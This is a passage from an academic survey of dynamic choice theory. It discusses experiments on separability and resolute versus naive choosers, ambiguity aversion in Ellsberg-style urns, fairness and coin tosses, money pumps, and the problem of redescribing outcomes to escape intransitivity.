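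*When Allais meets Ulysses* describes an experiment in which the same subjects faced several multistage gambles. The size of the probabilities was an important factor in whether they violated reduction, the principle that a staged gamble is equivalent to a one-off gamble with the same overall probabilities. So people who seem to change their minds between the one-off and staged versions may not have treated the two as equivalent.

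### Does surviving a risk affect the next choice?

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, tested separability directly on 377 volunteers at the University of Nottingham. The volunteers chose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. The others first picked squares on a screen, and picking a losing square ended the task with nothing. Some picked one square from a set of eight that contained six losing squares. The rest picked six squares from a set of eight that contained only one. Both of these groups therefore had a 25% chance of reaching the choice.

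| Earlier risk | Subjects | Reached the choice | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| One pick | 162 | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Six picks | 167 | 46 | 24 (52%) |

Machina's rule predicts that people will gamble more after facing a risk, while psychological research on mood suggests they will gamble less, because people who have just been lucky may not want to take another gamble. The differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

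Machina's rule makes a prediction about these subjects because, as a group, they did not choose as expected utility theory requires. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53% chose an 80% chance of £12 over £8 for certain, while 88% chose a 4% chance of £12 over a 5% chance of £8. If everyone followed Machina's rule, gambling should rise by close to the same 35 percentage points after a risk. The data rule out a rise that large, but the samples are too small to exclude one of about ten points.

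Careless mistakes would affect all three groups alike, so a clear difference between them would have been good evidence of history-dependent preferences. The lack of a difference is more ambiguous, because Machina's effect and the mood effect could cancel out. Cubitt and colleagues therefore asked subjects to explain their choices. Only 4 of the 144 who had made a choice mentioned the past. One of them wrote, "I don't believe I'm lucky enough to get it right twice."

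Experimenters usually ask each subject many questions and pay for one at random. The questions then form one large decision tree, and treating each answer as if it stood alone presupposes something like the separability that the experiments are meant to test. Giving each subject a single real choice avoids this circularity but is expensive. Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* seem to take more or less risk depending on their earlier luck, but as Cubitt and colleagues point out, contestants with different luck also face different prizes and offers.

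### Sorting people into types

To tell a resolute chooser from a naive one, an experimenter needs to know what the person planned, and plans are hard to observe. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, note that a subject has no incentive to report a plan honestly, and may start planning only because someone asked. Making the plan binding removes the later choice that the experimenter wants to study.

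One experiment used a task in which naive, resolute and sophisticated choosers behave differently. At the start, the subject can stop and take a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1, or go on. Going on gives a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of choosing between £30 and an 80% chance of £50. Consider someone who would take the £30 if offered only that choice, but whose favourite plan at the start is to go on and take the 80% chance of £50. A naive chooser goes on and, if they reach the second choice, changes their mind and takes the £30. Whether or not they reach it, they end up £1 worse off than if they had stopped. A resolute chooser goes on and sticks to the plan. A sophisticated chooser foresees the change of mind and stops at the start.

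A single response of this kind could still be a mistake, since people give different answers about 25–35% of the time when experimenters ask the same question twice. So Hey and Lotito had 50 students at the University of York play 12 decision trees and bid for the right to play each one. They fitted a model of each type of chooser, with an allowance for error, to each student's 24 responses. The bids help identify sophisticated choosers, who value a tree by what they expect to do in it. But naive and resolute choosers both value a tree by the plan they like best at the start, so only their later choices distinguish them.

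The best-fitting type was naive for 25 students, resolute for 20 and sophisticated for 5. Among the 28 who most clearly departed from expected utility theory, 15 were classed as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated. Hey and Lotito had expected resolute choice to be difficult. They suggest that the students worked out a strategy during the 15 minutes they had to spend on each set of trees.

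Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 71 subjects in Rome a different task. In each of 27 problems, the subject divided €40 between left and right. A random draw then selected one side, and the subject lost the money they had put on the other. They divided the remaining money between left and right again, and kept only what they had put on the side selected by a second draw. At the end, the experimenters paid each subject for one problem chosen at random.

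The table shows what the four types would do in one problem if they all had the same rank-dependent preferences. The gamble goes left with probability 60% at the first stage, and if it does, it goes left again with probability 80%.

| Chooser | Puts on left at first | Puts on left again | Share of remaining money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | 69% |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | 69% |
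| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | 81% |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | 69% |

Naive and resolute choosers make the same choice at the first stage because they have the same plan. At the second stage, resolute choosers carry out that plan, while naive, myopic and sophisticated choosers divide whatever they have left as if the problem had just begun. Myopic and sophisticated choosers also act alike in some of the 27 problems, so it takes several problems to tell them apart.

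Hey and Panaccione found that the resolute model fitted best for 39 of 71 subjects, the sophisticated for 16, the naive for 9 and the myopic for 7. For 35 of the 71, though, no model fitted significantly better than all the others, partly because all four types make the same choices if they maximise expected utility. Of the 35 subjects who clearly did not maximise expected utility, 24 could be classified with reasonable confidence, and 18 of those were resolute, 4 sophisticated and 2 myopic.

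To check their method, Hey and Panaccione simulated subjects of each type. The method mislabelled 12% of the myopic subjects as resolute, but none of the naive ones. All the simulated subjects had preferences of the assumed form, so the check doesn't test how well the method classifies real people whose preferences have another form. Half the subjects in the York experiment were naive, but hardly any in the Rome experiment were, so the share of each type probably depends a good deal on the task.

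Even so, a fair number of people seem able to act on an earlier plan, which McClennen's opponents denied. We can't tell from the choices alone whether these people preferred something else at the time, because McClennen's agent and Machina's agent divide the money in the same way. McClennen's agent might keep to its plan against its preference, whereas Machina's agent prefers the planned option by then.

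If a past risk mattered in itself, it should have mattered to the subjects in Nottingham too. But they had decided only which squares to pick before the risk, whereas the subjects in Rome had already divided their money with a second stage ahead of them. Perhaps people give weight to a plan they have started to carry out, but not to a risk they have survived. That would favour McClennen's account over Machina's, although the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

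Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, repeated the Rome design but didn't tell subjects the probabilities, which they had to estimate from a moving display of coloured squares. Of the 58 subjects who played for money, the experimenters classified 57% as expected utility maximisers, 36% as resolute, 5% as myopic and 2% as sophisticated. Of another 58 who played without payment, they classified 67% as expected utility maximisers and 24% as resolute.

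These figures need some caution, partly because the classification had no naive type. Naive choosers make the same first choice as resolute ones, so some may have ended up in the resolute group. The fitting also seems to have failed for some subjects. Expected utility is a special case of the preferences that Caferra and colleagues assumed for resolute choosers, so the resolute model should never fit much worse. But for about a third of the paid subjects, their program gave the resolute model the same four parameter values for every subject, and the model fit worse than expected utility, usually much worse. The program had probably stopped before finding the best fit, in which case the study may have missed some resolute choosers.

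### Changing a bet after learning something

People who dislike unknown odds also face a conflict between separability and dynamic consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) studied this conflict with 157 subjects in Rotterdam. They used a bag of 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 blue or yellow cards, in an unknown mix that was the same for both halves. Subjects named one colour for an odd card and one for an even card, and could win €10 if the card drawn matched.

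Naming red for both odd and even cards wins on 66 cards. Naming blue for odd and yellow for even wins on exactly 67, whatever the mix of blue and yellow, because each blue card missing from one half means an extra yellow card in the other. Someone who dislikes unknown odds should therefore prefer the blue and yellow combination. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let subjects choose again. If the card was odd, a bet on blue had unknown odds, while red still won on 33 cards out of 100. Switching to red then meant abandoning the original choice.

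To test separability, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared this last choice with an earlier bet that had no previous stage. The earlier bet used a separate bag of 100 cards, again with 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The comparison assumes that subjects saw the two bets as equivalent, although a different person had chosen the mix for each bag.

| Attitude to unknown odds | Subjects | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated separability |
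|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| Neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |

The neutral subjects had no reason to violate either principle, so their 21% violation rate gives a rough estimate of how often people made mistakes or switched arbitrarily between blue and yellow. The averse subjects violated separability only slightly more often than that, but they violated dynamic consistency more than twice as often. The pattern is clearest among the 22 averse subjects who started with the blue and yellow combination. After the announcement, 17 of them switched to red and only 4 kept their original choice.

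Overall, 66% of subjects satisfied dynamic consistency, but this figure probably overstates how consistent they were. Forty-three subjects had named red for both odd and even cards, which gave them one winning card fewer than the best combination, and many could satisfy both principles simply by naming red again. If these subjects don't count as consistent, the share falls to 39%. In an earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, in which subjects only imagined receiving the information, the share was 32%.

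The stakes were small, since choosing red over the better combination cost about five cents on average. More importantly, subjects didn't know that they would get a second choice, so their first answer wasn't a plan they expected to have to carry out. A naive chooser and a sophisticated one would have given the same first answer. Somebody who switched to red might still have kept a plan made knowing that a second choice was coming. The Rotterdam results therefore don't contradict the finding that many subjects in Rome were resolute.

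In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2020) studied how people plan as well as which principle they violate. The study classified most of the subjects who weren't neutral towards unknown odds as sophisticated. Caferra and colleagues, who also withheld the probabilities, had found only one sophisticated chooser among their 58 paid subjects.

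## Preferences about how an outcome comes about

The volunteers in Nottingham had survived a risk, but they chose much as if they had never faced it. A past risk seems to matter more when several people have shared it, because it may have made the result fair. Fairness is therefore one of the best cases for the view that a rational agent may violate separability.

### The coin and the treat

The economist Peter Diamond described the standard example in 1967. Someone has to give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie, who would benefit equally and deserve it equally. Many people would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Diamond was objecting to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, under which all three options are equally good. The preference for tossing also conflicts with expected utility theory. If giving the good to Robbie and giving it to Bobbie both have utility u, a coin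 toss between them has utility ½u + ½u = u.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the preference by supposing that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a one-half chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If a chance p is worth √p to the person who has it, for example, giving the good to Robbie is worth 1 in total, while tossing a coin is worth √½ + √½, or about 1.41.

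In Machina's example, a mother with two children and one treat would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) retells the story with the other child, Ben, arguing that his mother should toss again because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

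Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) point out in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that Ben's objection is harder to answer if his mother slightly prefers one result. Suppose she likes tossing a coin best, then giving the treat to Abigail, then giving it to Ben. If she judges every choice afresh, she will never give Ben the treat, even after he has won the toss.

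Machina's rule avoids this by counting the risk that Ben has already run. Abigail had a one-in-two chance of winning the toss, and the mother would have given Ben the treat if Abigail had lost. After the toss, the mother therefore compares her options by the overall chance each gives the children of getting the treat, measured from before the toss.

| What she does after Abigail wins | Abigail's overall chance | Ben's overall chance | Value |
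|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Abigail the treat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Tosses again | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.37 |
| Gives Ben the treat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bradley and Stefánsson answer the puzzle with the same fractions. A second toss would favour the child who lost the first one.

This answer assumes that the mother would have stopped if Ben had won. If she would have tossed again after either result, a second toss keeps the chances equal, and stopping now would give Abigail an overall chance of three in four. So the arithmetic supports sticking to whichever fair procedure she chose, but doesn't show that one toss is fairer than two. That seems right, since nobody objects to two tosses if the children know about both beforehand. Bradley and Stefánsson credit Ittay Nissan-Rozen with another reason not to toss again, which is that once Abigail has won, the treat is hers and Ben no longer has a claim to it.

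### A coin that costs something

The mother can keep her plan without giving anything up, because she doesn't mind which child gets the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson's harder example involves three people, R, B and G. The decision maker can give a good to R, or toss a coin to decide between B and G. Tossing uses up a small part of the good, ε.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to R | R gets 1 | R gets 1 |
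| Toss the coin | B gets 1 − ε | G gets 1 − ε |

The decision maker is impartial, so once the coin has landed she would rather see R get 1 than anybody else get 1 − ε. Giving the good to R is therefore better whichever way the coin lands. But tossing gives two people a chance instead of one. If ε is 0.1, the toss is worth 0.9 × 1.41, or about 1.27, on the square-root measure, while giving the good to R is worth 1. She prefers to toss when ε is below about 0.29.

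Now suppose that she can reconsider after the toss. The coin lands heads, and she can give 0.9 to B, as planned, or 1 to R. If only the amounts matter to her now, she gives the good to R and breaks her plan. This might seem excusable because the chances were her reason for tossing and they have now gone, but she could have foreseen it. A sophisticated agent would realise that it would give the good to R even after tossing, so that the toss would give B and G no chance, and would choose R at the start. Given reduction, it would have to choose R in the one-off version too, and the preference for tossing would be irrational.

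Bradley and Stefánsson think this argument is too pessimistic, since people often toss coins and abide by the result. On their view, having a chance can be a benefit in itself, which B and G both receive however the coin lands. Giving the good to R afterwards would destroy that benefit. The decision maker therefore prefers to give the good to B after heads, and can predict this preference when she decides to toss. She needs no willpower, and Bradley and Stefánsson count her as an example of Rabinowicz's wise choice.

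But she may not be able to destroy the benefit. If she sincerely meant to abide by the coin and then changed her mind, B and G had a chance beforehand, and she can't change that now. If she was always going to choose R, they never had a chance for her to take away. The value of the past chance gives her a reason to be someone who abides by coin tosses, but Gustafsson would ask, as he did about resolute choice, why she should act on that disposition now.

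She has a better answer if she cares about people getting what they have fairly won. After the coin lands heads, she can still honour the result or set it aside, so whether the winner gets what they fairly won depends on her present choice. Nissan-Rozen's point about ownership works the same way.

### Where to put the chance

Whether this decision maker violates separability depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we record only how much each person gets. After the toss, she gives 0.9 to B when she could give 1 to R, although she would have chosen R without a toss. Her preference depends on a toss that is already over, so she violates separability.

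We could instead include the toss in the descriptions of the outcomes. She then chooses between "B gets 0.9, having won a fair toss" and "R gets 1, after B won a fair toss". Everything she cares about is now in the outcomes still available, so separability holds. Bradley and Stefánsson grant that it holds only formally and that the philosophical idea behind it may still be violated.

The outcomes of the one-off choice also have to include the toss. If the outcome of tossing were still described there only as "B gets 0.9", the staged plan and the one-off option would no longer be the same prospect, and she would violate reduction by valuing them differently. But once the toss is included, giving the good to R is no longer better whichever way the coin lands, because she may prefer "B gets 0.9, having won a fair toss" to "R gets 1 with no toss". Diamond thought his example violated a basic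 principle of expected utility theory, but on this description it doesn't.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't choose between the descriptions, because the argument from broken plans fails under either one. They are right about this case, but the second description is safe only if there is some limit on what an outcome can include.

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) accepts part of the redescription. Losing a public toss may hurt less than being passed over, and a winner may enjoy the good more knowing the other person had a chance. If so, a public toss leads to better outcomes, and an expected utility maximiser can prefer it to an outright gift. Such an agent can also toss a coin to break a tie, or to stop a biased arbitrator from choosing a favourite. But it can't strictly prefer a secret toss that changes nobody's feelings. Peitler suspects that much of the coin's appeal disappears once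 we set these reasons aside.

### The Ellsberg urn

Bradley and Stefánsson defend some violations of Independence by appeal to the past, but they treat dislike of unknown odds differently, using the urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. The urn is the same as Jaffray's but with green balls instead of yellow, so 30 balls are red and 60 are black or green. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or green" to a bet on "red or green". In each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is green, so expected utility theory doesn't allow the preference to switch.

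People who choose this way face a problem if they learn whether the ball is green before they bet. Here are the chances before they learn this, and after they learn that the ball isn't green.

| Bet | Chance of winning before the news | Chance after "not green" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Black or green | 2/3 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
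| Red or green | Between 1/3 and 1 | Between 1/3 and 1 |

After the news, both pairs offer the same choice between red and black. An agent that respects separability has to choose the same colour in both, although it originally preferred red in one pair and black or green in the other.

The decision maker with the coin had a reason to stick to her plan, because abandoning it would have undone something valuable. Bradley and Stefánsson find no such lasting gain here. The news has changed what the agent knows about its chances, and betting as planned would mean ignoring that knowledge. They therefore keep separability and give up reduction. An agent that knows it will hear news before betting is in a different position from one that must bet without it, so the same agent may prefer "black or green" in the one-off choice and still plan to bet on red after hearing the news.

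They say the same about the Allais gambles. Someone who wants to avoid risk or regret can do so by taking the sure $1M in both staged lotteries, and surviving an earlier draw gives them no reason to choose differently. Such a person should therefore plan to take the $1M, as Frieda eventually does, even if they would gamble in the one-off version of the poor lottery.

Agents of this kind may pay to avoid information, but Bradley and Stefánsson think it begs the question to call that irrational. Their reply is convincing for coin tosses, because using a coin fairly requires deciding who gets the good on heads before finding out how it landed. It is less convincing for the urn, where Siniscalchi's bettor paid $10 to avoid information and ended up $10 poorer whatever the colour of the ball. The fee arguably bought a bet with known odds, but if known odds bring no lasting gain, this is a much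 smaller benefit than a fair chance for somebody else.

### Hill's definition of dynamic consistency

Hill's complaint about the usual definition of dynamic consistency applies directly to the urn. That definition divides the possibilities into groups, such as "green" and "not green", and compares the agent's present preferences with those it would have after learning which group is right, whether or not the agent expects to learn this. Hill's definition instead uses the contingencies the agent envisages. If the agent would like one bet at least as much as another in all of them, it must do so now, and if it would also strictly prefer that bet in any of them, it must strictly prefer it now.

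His example, an investor awaiting the results of a drug trial, has the same structure as the urn. Suppose the agent thinks it will hear "green", "not green", or nothing. It would rather hold the bet on red or green if it hears "not green", and the bet on black or green if it hears nothing. Because these later preferences differ, dynamic consistency doesn't determine which bet it should prefer now.

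In Hill's numerical example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to hearing nothing, and somewhere between 1/12 and 1/6 to hearing "green". It values each bet by the lowest chance of winning that its beliefs allow, which is about 53% for black or green, 39% for red or green, 28% for red, and zero for black. These values produce Ellsberg's preferences, and the agent satisfies both separability and Hill's version of dynamic consistency.

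But a money pump requires the agent to know what is coming. Hill proves that if the agent expects to hear only "green" or "not green", Hill's condition requires it to have beliefs that rule out Ellsberg's preferences. He concludes that a consistent agent with those preferences can't expect exactly that news, so the usual argument doesn't apply to it.

This is a good defence against a theorist who merely assumes that the agent has the theorist's tree in mind. But an exploiter can describe the tree to the agent, which must then give up Ellsberg's preferences for these bets while it waits for the news. It may still have them when no news is coming, so in practice it behaves rather like an agent that has given up reduction. Hill's agent does have one advantage over Siniscalchi's bettor, because it won't pay to avoid the news. It turns down free information only if accepting would mean losing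 other information it expected to receive.

### What a seller could charge for

Suppose a seller owns the only coin and charges the mother a tenth of the treat for each toss. One toss is worth 0.9 × 1.41, or 1.27, to her, and giving the treat outright is worth 1, so she buys a toss. The tenth she gives up is wasted if we count only how much treat the winner gets, but it lets her give each child an equal chance, which she couldn't have done for free.

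Now suppose the seller offers up to three tosses, each for a tenth of what is left, and the mother knows this. She can stop and hand over the treat at any point. If she ignores earlier tosses, she can be exploited even though she reasons backward:

1. After two tosses, 0.81 of the treat is left. Giving it outright is worth 0.81, while a third toss is worth 0.729 × 1.41, or about 1.03. She would buy the third toss.
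2. After one toss, she knows that a second will lead to a third. That prospect is still worth 1.03, and giving the treat outright is worth 0.9. She would buy the second toss.
3. At the start, buying a toss means buying all three, which is worth 1.03. Giving the treat outright is worth 1. She buys.

The winner gets 73% of the treat. If the mother had stopped after one toss, both children would have had the same chances and the winner would have had 90%. She has twice given up part of the treat for something she already had, which makes this a money pump. A mother who follows Machina's rule, or who thinks that the treat belongs to whoever wins the first toss, stops after one toss. In this case, taking the past into account protects the agent from exploitation.

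In *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (2010), Trautmann and Wakker suspected that people think about everyone's chances before a draw but only about the result afterwards. Andreoni and colleagues tested this with students in San Diego, who divided ten lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan households. A computer had already divided another ten, and one of the twenty tickets would win $10. If the computer had given eight tickets to household A and two to household B, students usually gave two to A and eight to B, which made the households' overall chances equal.

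Some students then learned that one of their own ten tickets had won, and they could divide those ten again. In 44% of cases, they had first equalised the overall chances and now switched to five tickets each. In 17%, they had first equalised the overall chances and kept their original division. In the example above, switching raises A's overall chance from 50% to 65%.

Most of the students who switched don't seem to have been breaking their own plans. When the experimenters asked 46 other students for instructions in advance, 57% of the instructions were to split the live tickets evenly. Students who had switched at every opportunity were also much more likely to want to keep the option than to give it up. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that many people want each act to be fair when they perform it, whatever the combined effect. The researchers acknowledge that some students may have found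 the hypothetical reasoning difficult.

A seller might be able to profit from someone like this. Suppose their ten tickets start evenly split. They pay a little to give eight to B, and if one of those ten tickets wins, they pay again to return to an even split. Each household ends up with the same chance as if they had done nothing, and the prize money is no larger. Nobody offered the students these trades, but many of them cared about their choices. In another version, students turned down a $5 larger prize 47% of the time when accepting it meant giving all their tickets to the household they had favoured less.

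Someone who pays for both changes to the tickets could say that they paid for two fair acts. But the two fees together change nobody's chances, whereas the mother's first fee changed the chances of someone she cared about. A fee for a procedure counts as a purchase if the agent, looking at the whole series, still thinks it got something of value that it couldn't have had for free. The mother's fee for the first toss meets this condition, but her fees for later tosses don't. The two fees for changing the tickets meet it only if the person values the fairness of each act apart from its effect on either household.

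Critics who count only outcomes will regard even the mother's first fee as a loss. But Thoma argued in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that this standard assumes that nobody may value a prospect for its own sake.

Peitler proposes a way to measure how much someone values the procedure. Two people care only about who ends up with an item, and the arbitrator is unbiased and doesn't know who they are. The arbitrator can give the item to one of them outright or use a device that destroys it with probability c and otherwise awards it to one of them at random. Peitler thinks that no risk of destroying the item is worth taking, since only one person can have it in the end. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two people's gains, the arbitrator would accept any c below 1, because that product is zero if one person gets the item outright.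 On the square-root measure, the arbitrator would accept any c below one half.

Someone who values fair chances can accept a one in a hundred risk of destroying the item without being willing to destroy it almost every time, which looks absurd, or nearly half the time, which perhaps does too. Peitler's assumptions rule out any benefit to the two people, so the arbitrator would be accepting the risk for fairness alone. That may be a strange thing to want at such a risk, but the arbitrator knows the risk and gets the fairness it wants.

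## Preferences that depend on the menu, and limits on redescribing outcomes

Once the decision maker with the coin counted "having won a fair toss" as part of an outcome, she no longer violated separability. The same kind of redescription helps people whose preferences vary with what else is on offer, because it can remove a cycle from preferences that few people would want to criticise. But it can remove every other cycle just as easily, which would leave no cyclic preferences for a money pump to exploit.

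### The guest and the coward

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells the economist Amartya Sen's 1993 story of a polite dinner guest. The host offers the guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest doesn't pick. The guest would take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but would politely take the small apple over the big one. These preferences form a cycle, which disappears if we split "getting the big apple" into two outcomes, one where taking it is rude and one where it isn't.

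Broome's man who goes mountaineering because staying at home would be cowardly has preferences with the same structure. Broome calls him Maurice, and Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the rest of his reasons. Maurice prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't trouble him, since he thinks of that as cultured. If we split "home" in two, he has a single ranking:

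home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice.

### Maurice in the Upfront Money Pump

Suppose Maurice is due to spend the weekend at home, and an exploiter puts him through the Upfront Money Pump with home as A, Rome as B and mountaineering as C. The exploiter first asks for a fee to leave him at home, then offers Rome, then mountaineering. Maurice's choices depend on what makes staying at home cowardly. It might be cowardly only if he directly refuses mountaineering, or it might be cowardly as long as he could have gone mountaineering at some point in the series.

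| Where the series ends | If only a direct refusal is cowardly | If it is enough that he could have gone |
|---|---|---|
| He pays at node 1 | Home without cowardice, minus the fee | Home with cowardice, minus the fee |
| He accepts at node 2 | Rome | Rome |
| He accepts at node 3 | Mountaineering | Mountaineering |
| He refuses everything | Home with cowardice | Home with cowardice |
| What he does | Pays at node 1 | Goes to Rome |

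In both cases he would go mountaineering at node 3, so he would choose Rome at node 2. If only a direct refusal is cowardly, he pays at node 1, because he prefers home without cowardice to Rome even after the fee. He gets something he couldn't have had for free, since staying home without paying would have meant turning down mountaineering directly, which he ranks last. If staying home is cowardly whenever he could have gone mountaineering, then paying to avoid the invitation is cowardly too, so he refuses to pay and goes to Rome.

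Neither result is a loss by his own standards. He also cannot lose by those standards in any other tree without chance events, as long as he reasons backward and has one ranking of all the ways the tree can end, because he will then reach the ending he ranks highest.

Filipović argues that an exploiter can still get Maurice's money. Suppose Maurice is due to go mountaineering. He pays to go to Rome instead, then pays again to stay at home. The exploiter now offers him mountaineering again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time to go mountaineering and is back where he started. Broome had called this unfair because the last offer makes staying at home worse than it was when Maurice paid for it, as though someone "stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović replies that the exploiter has no unfair advantage, since he knows nothing that Maurice doesn't.

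But Filipović's pump works only if Maurice takes each offer as it comes. If he knows about all three offers, he can see that buying a weekend at home would end with him paying to go mountaineering, and he prefers Rome to that. So he pays once, for Rome, and refuses the second trade. He ends up with something he prefers to what he had, at a price he was willing to pay.

### Herb's shares

Nothing in this defence depends on cowardice in particular. Filipović describes an investor called Herb, who is choosing between shares in three car makers. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we split "Fiat" according to the alternative, Herb has a single ranking too:

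Fiat rather than Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat rather than Volkswagen.

Herb can now go through the Upfront Money Pump exactly as Maurice did. He pays a fee to keep his Fiat shares at node 1, and explains that the free ones at node 3 would have been "Fiat rather than Volkswagen", the outcome he likes least. The same redescription works for any cycle of A, B and C, because we can replace A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". If redescribing outcomes this way is always allowed, no preferences can violate transitivity, so requiring transitivity rules nothing out. Philosophers call this the emptiness problem.

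In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argued that redescribing outcomes is fatal to a popular view of rationality. A moderate Humean, named after David Hume, holds that no preference is irrational in itself and that only combinations of preferences can be. If redescription makes every combination consistent, the moderate Humean has to allow any preferences. The only way to avoid this is to say that rationality forbids some individual preferences, such as a preference between Herb's two kinds of Fiat, and a Humean can't say that. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

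Herb is a slightly awkward example of this, because Filipović says that his only objective is a higher return. Fiat shares earn the same whatever he turned down to keep them, and the fee reduces his return, so he fails by his own standards and a Humean can criticise him for it. Filipović also imagines that Herb expects Italian shares to do worse when the alternative is German, because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. A Humean can criticise that preference too, since Hume allowed criticism of preferences that rest on false beliefs. The emptiness problem arises only if Herb knows that the returns are the same and still cares, for its own sake, which shares he was offered instead.

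### Which differences may matter

Broome offered two ways to limit redescription. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Herb therefore has only one Fiat to consider under the first, and two that he must like equally under the second. Broome regarded the two approaches as essentially the same condition, since Herb's preferences are cyclic again under both.

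For Broome, a difference justifies a preference if it makes one outcome better than the other. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so if turning down mountaineering is cowardly, Maurice may distinguish his two weekends at home. Filipović tests this with another version of Maurice, who has the same preferences for a different reason. At home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down real ones. Filipović thinks we can't tell whether feeling silly makes the weekend worse without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally care about it, which is what the test was meant to settle. And if feeling silly counts, Herb's hatred of certain pairings should count too.

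An account of what is good for people could avoid this circularity. If feeling silly is unpleasant, and unpleasant feelings make a weekend worse, Maurice may take them into account. The same account would permit Herb's preference if keeping Fiat over Volkswagen really made him miserable, but that seems acceptable, since a man who would lie awake over his shares has a reason to avoid them. Broome's limit would still rule out Herb's preference if he felt nothing either way. But decision theory would then depend on a theory of what is good, and people disagree about that far more than they disagree about transitivity.

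Gustafsson's version of this limit, which he used against resolute choosers, treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. It makes no reference to goodness. He also needs it to block a simpler escape from the Upfront Money Pump. An agent might say that it prefers A⁻ to B, but prefers B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A", and so refuse to pay at node 1. Gustafsson answers that rationality requires indifference between A⁻ and "A⁻ when I could have kept A", because the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

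His principle faces a puzzle about the coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Rationality arguably requires indifference between cups that taste the same, so the principle would make one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, which makes one the same as three. But the drinker may prefer three lumps to one, so those must be different outcomes. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three and a cup with two doesn't. This solves the puzzle, but it means a difference can be worth caring about even when nobody could taste it by comparing the two cups directly.

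### Preferences over impossible choices

The philosopher James Dreier looked for a limit that a Humean could accept. If Maurice prefers non-cowardly home to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer non-cowardly home to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying home cowardly. But he can imagine it and ask what he would want if the cowardice could somehow be taken away. Dreier counts Maurice as rational if he would then rather stay home. He counts Maurice's preferences as irrational if Maurice would still rather go mountaineering, or if Maurice had never noticed the cycle and doesn't care what the alternatives are.

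Mamou objects to the test with two more examples of travellers. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for her the special pair is home and Rome. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more than skiing, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. But she presumably wouldn't prefer home to the mountains even in imagination, so she fails the test. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she happens to prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to the mountains. She passes, although this extra preference has nothing to do with the homesickness that explains her cycle.

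Dreier could reply that Mamou splits the wrong outcome. Mauricette cares about the difference between Rome with homesickness and Rome without it, so the relevant comparison is between home and Rome without homesickness, and she surely prefers the latter. Mamou anticipates a reply like this and objects that people would then have to check every such comparison before they could call themselves rational. That seems too pessimistic, since the reason a person gives for the cycle usually shows which outcome to split.

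Herb is a more serious problem for the test because, as Filipović points out, he can easily add the preferences it requires. He prefers "Fiat rather than Renault" to Volkswagen, and also to "Fiat rather than Volkswagen". He therefore passes, as would anyone who cares about the alternatives consistently enough. The test still rules out some people. The academic who wavered between rank and salary fails it if he admits that a full professorship is the same job to him whatever else the dean offers.

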